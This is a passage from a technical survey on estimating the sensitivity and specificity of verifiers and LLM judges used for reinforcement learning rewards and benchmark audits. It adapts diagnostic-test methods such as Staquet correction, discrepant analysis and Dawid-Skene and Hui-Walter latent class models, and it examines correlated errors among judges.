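If the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9, and all its mistakes fall on responses that the reviewer also gets wrong, then ξ and ε reach their largest possible values, 0.045 and 0.08, and the numerator is 0.0625. The apparent sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.91 and the apparent specificity from 0.81 to 0.94. The apparent specificity is now higher than the true value of 0.9. The apparent sensitivity is still too low, because the reviewer also makes mistakes that the verifier doesn't share.

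Shared errors make the verifier look more accurate than it is only when they raise its measured accuracy by more than the reference's other mistakes lower it. For specificity, the numerator must exceed $c(1-Se_R)J_V$, which is 0.0425 here. For sensitivity, it must exceed $(1-c)(1-Sp_R)J_V$, which is 0.085, and in this example it cannot. When the two effects cancel, the audit's figure is correct only by coincidence.

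Medical tests tend to share mistakes when they rely on the same biology, or when both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Subtil and colleagues note that errors can also be negatively related, for example when two tests pick up different groups of patients. The new test then looks even worse than it would if the errors were independent.

A verifier can make the same mistakes as the reference if both rely on the same model or related ones. For example, a grader from GPT-4's family might misread the same patient notes that GPT-4 misread for the MedCalc-Bench answer key. An audit against that key would count those shared errors as correct decisions. Ye and colleagues point out that it is circular to have AI systems help build the benchmarks used to judge AI systems.

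*ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how models revise diagnoses, tested for a related problem, whether a judge favors its own answers. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models it evaluated. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 diagnoses without seeing the judge's decisions, and their choices matched the judge's in 78.9% of ratings of its own answers and 81.0% of ratings of other models' answers. The similar rates are some evidence against favoritism, although only ten of the 70 diagnoses were GPT-5-mini's own. Even a judge that treats its own answers fairly may still share its model family's misconceptions with an answer key.

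Errors that a verifier shares with the reference are most harmful when a developer is choosing between verifiers. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused fairly little bias in the measured difference between two tests, except when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This could easily happen when a developer compares a grader from the same model family as the answer key with a grader from another family.

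### Correcting for a reference with known error rates

If someone has already measured the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the verifier's. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues examine a correction that Staquet and others proposed in 1981. Let $N$ be the number of responses, $n_V$ the number that the verifier accepts and $n_R$ the number that the reviewer approves. Let $x$ be the number that only the verifier accepts and $y$ the number that only the reviewer approves. Then

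$$Se_V = \frac{Sp_R\,n_V - x}{n_R - (1-Sp_R)\,N}, \qquad Sp_V = \frac{Se_R\,(N-n_V) - y}{Se_R\,N - n_R}$$

In the example, the verifier accepts 1,050 responses, including 175 that the reviewer rejected, and it rejects 225 that she approved. The corrected sensitivity is (0.8 × 1,050 − 175) ÷ (1,100 − 400), which is 665 ÷ 700, or 0.95. The corrected specificity is (0.9 × 950 − 225) ÷ (1,800 − 1,100), which is 630 ÷ 700, or 0.9. The method works because the reviewer's errors shrink the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, her J of 0.7. For sensitivity, the verifier accepts 950 of the 1,000 responses that are actually correct, and 665 and 700 are 70% of those numbers.

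Correcting for errors in the reference can change a clinical decision. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsy. When they assumed that the biopsy had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91, the cell test's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.65 to 0.89 and its estimated specificity from 0.89 to 0.96.

The correction requires knowing the reference's error rates on the kind of responses being audited. A reviewer's accuracy on easy questions may be a poor guide to her accuracy on hard ones. When the rates are uncertain, an auditor can repeat the correction with a range of values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, which evaluated software that reads head scans for strokes, did this with reference sensitivities from 0.95 to 0.99 and specificities from 0.97 to 0.999. The researchers also drew 50,000 pairs of rates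 from probability distributions and discarded any pair that implied a negative number of patients.

Impossible results can also come from chance. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction sometimes gave sensitivities or specificities above 1 or below 0 when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill. The denominator is then close to zero, so small random fluctuations greatly change the corrected estimate. The same problem can arise in RLVR, where a policy may get nearly all of a set of questions right or wrong.

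The correction also assumes independent errors, and modest violations are enough to make it inaccurate. In the example with 2,000 responses, independence implies that the verifier and the reviewer both misjudge 25. If they both misjudged 60, with their individual error rates unchanged, the corrected sensitivity would be 1.00 and the corrected specificity 0.95, and neither value would look suspicious. For the copying verifier, the corrected sensitivity is 1.26, which is impossible and so reveals that an assumption has failed.

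### Checking only the disagreements

When nobody knows the reference's error rates, it seems sensible to have experts review only the cases where the verifier and the reference disagree. Epidemiologists call this discrepant analysis when they use it to evaluate a new test. An additional test, the resolver, settles each disagreement, and its verdict replaces the reference's. Where the new test and the reference agree, they assume that both are right.

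The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. An error-free resolver then examines the nine disagreements and finds the new test correct in eight. The revised table shows agreement on 219 patients, or 99.5%, and implies that the new test has a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 98%. But both tests missed the disease in six patients and wrongly found it in another. Because the tests agreed on those seven patients, nobody rechecked them. The new test's true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86%.

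The design creates bias because the revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even resolving disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. The new test also helps determine which of the reference's verdicts are rechecked, so it influences the standard against which it is judged.

Subtil and colleagues partly defend discrepant analysis. They consider a disease that affects 10% of patients, a new test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and two less sensitive tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test has an apparent sensitivity of 0.56 when one of the less sensitive tests serves as the reference. Discrepant analysis, which uses the other to resolve disagreements, gives 0.94, which is too high but much closer to the true value of 0.9. Subtil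 and colleagues add that overestimating a medical test is usually more harmful than underestimating it, and the same seems true of a verifier that will supply rewards.

That defense depends on the verifier and the reviewer sharing few mistakes. The copying verifier never disagrees with the reviewer, so the resolver has nothing to examine. The apparent sensitivity and specificity stay at 1, although the verifier and the reviewer are both wrong about the same 300 of the 2,000 responses.

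Audits of AI benchmarks often resemble discrepant analysis, with a model's answers as the new test and the answer key as the reference. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. On four of them, they saw only questions where the grader had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. Across three of these four benchmarks, they blamed the question, the key or the grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four.

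On the fourth set, the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, while the set shrank from 202 questions to 116. The number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91, so the rise comes from the smaller denominator. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but the physicists never saw any flawed questions on which the model had matched a wrong answer key, so those still count as successes.

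This doesn't mean the improvement is mostly an illusion. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, physicists did not limit their review to the model's failures. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The selective audits show that many of the disputed answers were wrong, but not how many of the undisputed ones were.

Other auditors acknowledge this limit. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports inspecting every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. It calls the resulting error count a lower bound, because this method misses a bad question if all the models agree with the key. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), researchers flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where at least half the models chose the same answer and the key had another. An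 automated check of 998 flagged questions found that 23.8% had wrong labels, and the researchers declined to apply that rate to the rest of the benchmarks. The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit also saw only disputed questions.

A random sample of the agreements would supply the missing information. Suppose an expert checks a tenth of the copying verifier's agreements with the reviewer, 110 acceptances and 90 rejections. On average, she finds 20 wrong acceptances and 10 wrong rejections. Multiplying by ten, she estimates 200 false positives and 100 false negatives, which gives the true sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8. In a benchmark audit, the same kind of sample could be used to estimate how often a model gets credit for matching a wrong answer key.

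The weighting is essential if the expert checks all the disagreements but only some of the agreements, because the usual formulas would otherwise give disagreements too much influence. Small samples can also miss rare errors. Even if 100 randomly chosen agreements all prove correct, the rate of shared mistakes could still be about 3%. The FDA adds that the resolver must be a genuine reference standard. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) say in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* that more research is needed on whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias when the resolver is another imperfect test.

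### An LLM judge tested against physicians

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, treated an LLM judge as a diagnostic test and physicians as the reference standard. Four models answered medical questions, many of which lacked information a doctor would need. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt telling it to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite answer if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each response was unsafely overconfident, meaning roughly that it gave a firm diagnosis or plan without enough information.

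The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 49.3% of the 1,200 responses to the ordinary prompt and 24.7% of the 1,200 responses to the cautious one, a drop of 24.7 points. A second judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, found a drop of only 13.1 points. Among the responses that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147, while Sonnet alone flagged 15.

Three physicians reviewed samples of the responses without knowing the model, the prompt or either judge's verdict. In a balanced sample of 120, they considered 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. A second sample of 90 concentrated on responses that GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and Sonnet had passed. The physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 of these that they could judge. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of this sample because that physician had called 87.8% of the responses unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first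 sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

Neither sample contained enough unsafe responses to measure how many the judge missed. Afrasyab therefore drew another 72 responses, choosing prompts and questions likely to produce unsafe answers and ignoring both judges' verdicts. This avoids the flaw of discrepant analysis, because selection did not depend on whether the judge and the physicians would agree. The physicians could assess 66 of the responses and called six unsafe by majority vote. The judge had flagged all six, for a sensitivity of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.00). It had also flagged about 27 of the 60 responses that the physicians considered safe, for a specificity of 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67).

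A positive result is a warning in this study but an acceptance by the verifier in RLVR, so the two rates are swapped. If GPT-5.4-nano were used to reward safe answers, it would reject nearly every unsafe response but also almost half of the safe ones.

The physicians are an imperfect reference too. Two of them agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92), but the third agreed with them only moderately (0.51 to 0.57). If they overlooked some unsafe responses that the judge caught, the true specificity is higher than 0.55. But even if they overlooked six, as many as they found, it would rise only to 0.61 (33 out of 54). The sensitivity is much less certain because it is based on only the six unsafe responses they found. Afrasyab was the sole author, and his own company funded the work, although it has no ties to the model developers.

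Other judges may do better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but reliability varied substantially with the task, the grading criteria and the model. In *ROUNDS*, the physicians confirmed just 68.7% of the matches the judge accepted, even though it only had to match a diagnosis to a list of options.

The judge's error rate also seems to depend on which responses it grades. If its specificity were 0.55 everywhere, it would flag at least 45% of any large set of responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 24.7% of the responses to the cautious prompt, so its specificity there must have been at least 0.75. The gap between the two judges also varied by model, from 5 percentage points for Grok 4.3 to 54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using 0.55 in a correction formula for a different model or prompt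 could therefore give a badly wrong answer.

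## Estimating error rates when no answer is known to be right

An auditor can correct for a reviewer's mistakes only if someone has estimated how often she makes them. Around 1980, statisticians found a way to do this without knowing which responses are correct. When several reviewers assess the same responses, their agreements and disagreements provide evidence of how accurate each reviewer is.

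*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate such error rates for patients' medical records. Its latent class model assumes that each patient belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, such as ill or healthy, and that each observer reports the class with their own error rates. For verifiers, the classes are "correct" and "incorrect".

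The calculation starts with a guess at the probability that each response is correct, such as the share of judges who accept it. It uses these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to recalculate the probabilities. It repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

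The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of all responses are correct, one judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and two others have 0.7 for both. The better judge accepts a response and the other two reject it. Correct responses produce this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, and incorrect ones with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The response is therefore about 62% likely to be correct, though a majority vote would reject it.

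### Two verifiers and two sets of questions

With only two verifiers, a single set of questions doesn't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two populations with different prevalences are enough if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the tests' errors are conditionally independent.

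Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to easy questions and 1,000 to hard ones, and two verifiers check every response. Verifier 1 is a program that compares final answers, and verifier 2 is a language model that reads the reasoning.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 582 | 237 |
| Only the program accepts | 158 | 103 |
| Only the language model accepts | 118 | 213 |
| Both reject | 142 | 447 |

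Let $i$ be the program's decision and $j$ the language model's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. In question set $g$, the probability of each combination is

$$p_{gij} = c_g\,Se_1^{\,i}(1-Se_1)^{1-i}\,Se_2^{\,j}(1-Se_2)^{1-j} + (1-c_g)(1-Sp_1)^{i}Sp_1^{\,1-i}(1-Sp_2)^{j}Sp_2^{\,1-j}$$

Both verifiers accept, for example, with probability $c_g Se_1 Se_2 + (1-c_g)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$. The likelihood of the whole table is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of its observed count:

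$$L = \prod_{g}\prod_{i,j} p_{gij}^{\,n_{gij}}$$

The method chooses the values that make this likelihood as large as possible. There are six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. The table has eight counts, but each column must add up to 1,000, which leaves six free observations. A single question set would provide three free observations for five unknowns. With three verifiers, one set is enough, because it provides seven free observations for seven unknowns.

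In this example, simple algebra gives the answer. A verifier's acceptance rate is its false positive rate plus $c$ times its Youden's J, so the difference between the two sets depends only on J and the difference in prevalence. The program accepts 74% of the easy set and 34% of the hard set, and the language model accepts 70% and 45%. With E for easy and H for hard,

$$(c_E-c_H)J_1 = 0.40, \qquad (c_E-c_H)J_2 = 0.25$$

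The verifiers also agree more often than chance would predict. In the easy set, unrelated decisions would lead both to accept 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% of responses, but they both accept 58.2%. The excess is 6.4 percentage points in the easy set and 8.4 in the hard set. If their errors are independent, the excess exists only because both verifiers are responding to correctness, and it equals

$$c_E(1-c_E)J_1J_2 = 0.064, \qquad c_H(1-c_H)J_1J_2 = 0.084$$

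These four equations, which use only the eight counts and no known answers, have a solution at $c_E$ = 0.8 and $c_H$ = 0.3. J is then 0.40 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for the program and 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 for the language model. The program's false positive rate is 0.74 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1, so its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.9. The same steps give the language model a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7.

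Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, with false negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. The sanatorium study had also tested 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these cases and Tine missed 3.3%, which is close to the estimates, although this comparison checks only the false negative rates.

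### The mirror solution

The four equations have a second solution, in which 20% of the easy responses and 70% of the hard ones are correct. The program then has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.1, and the language model has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.2. These values predict the same counts because they only swap "correct" and "incorrect". Statisticians call this label switching, and collecting more data can't resolve it.

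Choosing between the two solutions requires an assumption from outside the data. Hui and Walter assume that the established test has a positive J. Every J changes sign in the mirror solution, so assuming the sign for one verifier is enough. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the Dawid-Skene model to panels of LLM judges, instead chooses the labels that agree better with the majority vote, which amounts to trusting the majority in general.

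A positive J is a modest requirement. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested a small judge that accepted 79% of incorrect responses. It accepted correct ones slightly more often, so its J was 0.09. But J was zero or negative in 7 of the 42 settings they examined, always on hard questions where the judge had no reference answer. They also simulated a judge with a J of −0.30 and found that a model that assumed a positive J overestimated the prevalence by 30 percentage points.

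A developer using RLVR would want to know whether a verifier favors incorrect responses, but the estimation method has to assume that it doesn't.

### Do the assumptions hold for verifiers?

For the method to work, the question sets must have different prevalences, the error rates must be the same in each set, and the errors must be conditionally independent (de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues, 2019, *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*).

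A developer can easily get two sets with different prevalences by separating easy questions from hard ones, or by taking responses from an early and a late stage of training. For data with no obvious division, *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes using another latent class model to make the split. The difference in prevalence needs to be large, because otherwise the acceptance rates would hardly differ and chance fluctuations would dominate the estimates.

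The assumption of equal error rates is harder to defend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. Sensitivity rose steadily as the problems became easier, while specificity showed no clear trend. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the mistakes were harder to detect, so specificity fell substantially, while sensitivity rose only a little.

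The two obvious ways to divide the data, by difficulty and by policy, therefore both cause trouble. The verifiers' sensitivity changes with difficulty, and their specificity changes between an early policy and a later, stronger one. A program that compares numbers with an answer key may be less affected than a language model that has to work out the answer. Among language models, Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose judges lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the error rates of judges that read records of AI agents' actions can't in general be carried over from one agent to another.

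Epidemiologists try to choose groups that differ in prevalence but not in test accuracy, as de Araujo Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012) advise in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*. They can also check whether accuracy is the same across groups by fitting the model separately to different parts of the data. When de Bronsvoort and colleagues did this with blood samples from 1,473 cattle in two regions of Cameroon, they got similar error rates in each. But the sensitivities were very uncertain (0.66 to 0.99 for one test, even with all the data), so the check could easily have missed a moderate difference.

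A developer can tell which of two policies is better without knowing the verifier's error rates, provided those rates are the same for both policies and the verifier's J is positive. The policy with the higher acceptance rate then also has the higher prevalence. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove this for accept-or-reject verdicts and show that it can fail when judges give scores on three or more levels. They also note that a model may have different error rates when judging its own answers than when judging those of other models.

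Conditional independence is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. A program that runs code and a language model that reads it may be close to conditionally independent, but two language models trained on much the same text probably aren't.

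The next table shows what the Hui-Walter method would return from very large samples of the easy and hard responses if one assumption failed. In the shared-error case, each verifier's error rates stay the same, but 76% of correct responses are accepted by both verifiers instead of 72%, and 7% of incorrect ones instead of 3%. In the last column, both verifiers' sensitivities are 20 percentage points lower on the hard set.

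| | True value | Estimate with shared errors | Estimate with lower sensitivity on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, easy set | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Prevalence, hard set | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Program's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 (true value 0.70 on hard set) |
| Program's specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Language model's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 (true value 0.60 on hard set) |
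| Language model's specificity | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Shared errors make both verifiers look better than they are. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes the same effect for positively correlated laboratory tests. When sensitivity falls on hard questions, the method attributes some of the lost acceptances to a lower prevalence of correct responses, and estimates that 12% of the hard responses are correct when 30% are. In both cases the estimates look plausible and the model fits the counts perfectly. With six unknowns and six free observations, no data are left over to reveal the problem.

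### What the judgments have in common

More verifiers would provide extra observations, which would let statisticians add terms for correlated errors, but the estimates would still depend on describing the correlation correctly. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that if a model describes the correlation between tests wrongly, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can all be biased. With few tests, models that make different assumptions about the correlation may fit the data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which estimates are right. *Latent Class Analysis*, which examines tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of correlation are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

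The extra terms also use up degrees of freedom quickly. Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, applied four tests for a tapeworm to 300 foxes, which gives 15 degrees of freedom. They assumed that one test never gave a false positive, but their first model still had 17 unknowns, nine of them for correlated errors, which was more than the counts alone could determine. They then dropped the correlations whose estimates were zero.

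A latent class model is fitted to find the hidden division between responses that best explains why the judges agree. That division may be between correct and incorrect responses, but it could also be between responses that match a shared misconception and those that don't. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and shows that the accuracy estimates are based on the associations between results. It adds that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

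Suppose the program and the language model in the example both use the same answer key. The Hui-Walter method would then split the 1,000 easy responses into 800 that match the key and 200 that don't. If 100 of the 800 match a wrong answer in the key and 50 of the 200 are correct, 250 responses are actually incorrect. The program accepts 90% of the first 100 and 10% of the other 150, or 105 of the 250, so its true specificity is 0.58. The method would still report 0.90, because the program rejects 90% of the responses that don't match the key.

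Without assumptions about how the judges err, their verdicts are consistent with any prevalence of correct responses from 0 to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* by observing that any pattern of verdicts could have come from judges who treat correct and incorrect responses in exactly the same way. Assuming that correct responses get at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal.

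Outside knowledge about accuracy helps. If a developer knew only that the program's sensitivity and specificity were both at least 0.8, its 74% acceptance rate on the easy set would imply a prevalence between 67.5% and 92.5%. This range is wide, but it allows for any dependence among the judges. When there are several judges, Chen and colleagues recommend recording each judge's verdict, because a count of votes discards useful information. In their example of three language models labeling toxic text, recording the individual verdicts roughly halved the width of the range.

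*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses labeled data to check what can be learned from agreement between models. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so its error rate is a ceiling on their rate of shared mistakes. The study estimates this ceiling with the Dawid-Skene method, compares it with the measured rate of shared mistakes, and concludes that such estimates do not replace labels.

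### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to summarize shared errors is the effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of judges in a panel of $k$ is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. It equals $k$ when the judges' errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, it approaches an upper limit of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judges' errors.

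In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

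All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-weighted votes closed at most 11% of this gap across four datasets, even when given the correct labels.

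Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a panel that sides with 45 of the 100 people counts as entirely wrong. But the result doesn't depend only on ambiguous sentences, because the same panel was worth about 2.0 votes when it judged which of two AI responses was better.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker average correlation, 0.206, in a panel of ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of AI responses, the panel was worth 3.51 independent votes. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs and were worth only 1.41 votes. Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

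A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate, because the effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. On the same 400 pairs, the majority of the three strong models was right 93% of the time. The majority of the ten weaker judges was right only 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong, even though those ten judges were worth 3.75 effective votes.

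Overlap in the judges' errors is the main concern for a latent class model, because a model that assumes independence treats a unanimous panel as very strong evidence. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine independent judges of similar accuracy would achieve. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a measure based on how evenly the votes split has the same problem, since it gives a unanimous panel the same value whether the panel is right or wrong.

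### Asking the same judge ten times

Asking one judge repeatedly is cheaper than assembling a panel. Because the judge's verdicts can differ, they may look like separate opinions, and Zhang and Martinez tested whether they are.

They used 250 responses from VerifyBench, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer. They took 150 from its regular part, where half the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder part, where 24% of the sampled responses were correct. At least two people had labeled each response, and a third had settled disagreements. Seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters judged every response ten times under each of three prompts. The first was the benchmark's standard prompt, the second also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third withheld the reference answer. This produced 52,500 judgments in 42 settings,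 one for each combination of model, prompt and part of the benchmark.

The judges mostly repeated their own verdicts when asked again about the same response. On the balanced part, the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge on the same response was 0.50 to 0.93, even after separating correct from incorrect responses. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often would hardly help, since going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least correlated judge under the standard prompt.

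An ordinary latent class model uses a binomial model for the number of acceptances out of ten, which assumes that the verdicts are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. If a judge makes the same mistake ten times, the model counts the nine repeats as independent confirmation, so a consistent judge looks accurate even when it is wrong. The model underestimated the total error rate (the false positive rate plus the false negative rate) in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from the human labels.

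Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which gives each response its own probability of acceptance. Some incorrect responses may fool the judge nearly every time and others almost never. The probability of $k$ acceptances out of $N$ is

$$P(k) = c\;\mathrm{BB}(k;\,N,\,Se,\,\rho) + (1-c)\;\mathrm{BB}(k;\,N,\,1-Sp,\,\rho)$$

Here BB is the beta-binomial distribution of the number of acceptances, where each response's acceptance probability comes from a beta distribution with mean $Se$ or $1-Sp$. The correlation $\rho$ controls how much that probability varies between responses, and $\rho = 0$ gives the binomial model. If the correlation is known, three verdicts per response are enough to determine the unknowns. If it isn't, four verdicts can leave two solutions even after ruling out the mirror image, while five are enough for almost all parameter values.

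| Model | Part of the benchmark | Intervals containing the prevalence | Intervals containing the false acceptance rate | Average width of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Balanced | 62% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Binomial | Hard | 52% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Beta-binomial | Balanced | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Beta-binomial | Hard | 90% | 57% | 0.38 |

The 90% coverage on the balanced part is a large improvement, but an interval for the false acceptance rate that is 0.53 wide covers more than half of all possible values. This width correctly reflects how little information ten verdicts from one judge contain, and the interval is useful mainly for preventing false confidence. Most of the failures on the hard part came from the seven settings in which J was zero or negative.

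The beta-binomial model can separate correct from incorrect responses only because it also assumes that acceptance probabilities follow a beta distribution in each group, with the same correlation in both. Even when this assumption holds, the model becomes inaccurate if the correlation is strong. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and ten verdicts per response, it underestimated that rate by 0.02 at a correlation of 0.5 and by 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 88% of the time at the lower correlation and 36% at the higher one. Many of the real judges had correlations in this range, although the coverage figures aren't directly comparable with those in the main study, which used a different type of interval.

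The judge's J almost entirely determined how well the model identified individual correct responses. Zhang and Martinez measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher estimated probability than an incorrect one. That chance averaged 96% when J was above 0.8, 70% when J was between 0.2 and 0.5, and 48%, no better than guessing, when J was below 0.2.

### What a few known answers add

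A small labeled sample can determine the sign of J and reduce reliance on untestable assumptions. Zhang and Martinez revealed the human labels for 10% of the responses and refitted the model without requiring J to be positive. The average error in estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the settings with a positive J, and from 27.3 to 4.0 in the other seven.

These gains are probably overstated. Zhang and Martinez chose the labeled responses so that the share of correct ones was close to the share in the full sample, which nearly reveals the prevalence. An auditor who doesn't know the true verdicts has to label a random sample instead. In a separate simulation with randomly selected labels, the estimates were still approximately unbiased, so labels do seem to help, but a handful will help less than the main experiment suggests.

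Labels did not help the model judge the remaining responses. In settings with a J of about 0.16, labeling 5% of the responses lowered the chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one from 65% to 52%. With so few labels and such a weak judge, 6 of 15 fits got the direction of J wrong and ranked the responses in reverse. A developer can use an accurate prevalence estimate to measure how well the policy performs overall, but training needs a reward for each response, and knowing the prevalence does not make a weak verifier better at judging individual responses.

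Labels may also reduce the problem that Albert and Dodd identified. According to the US National Institutes of Health, they later found that having gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. If only the prevalence matters and the labeled responses are a random sample, prediction-powered inference needs fewer assumptions than a latent class model. It uses the labels to correct an average of the judge's verdicts.

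In medicine and law, the people who supply these labels also make mistakes. Zhang and Martinez treated the human labels as the truth, but found that some of the responses the judges disagreed on most were hard to label. They suggest extending the model to treat human labels as another imperfect measurement. Such a model would again need an assumption about whether people and language models make the same mistakes.

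## What random verifier errors do to training

After estimating a verifier's sensitivity and specificity, we can work out how its errors affect a model trained on its decisions. The calculation is simplest when the errors are random, meaning their probability depends only on whether the response is correct.

### How errors shrink the signal

Take a verifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a question that the policy answers correctly 20% of the time. A correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9. An incorrect response earns a reward only when the verifier makes a mistake, so its expected reward is 0.1. In general,

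$$E[r \mid \text{correct}] - E[r \mid \text{incorrect}] = Se - (1 - Sp) = J$$

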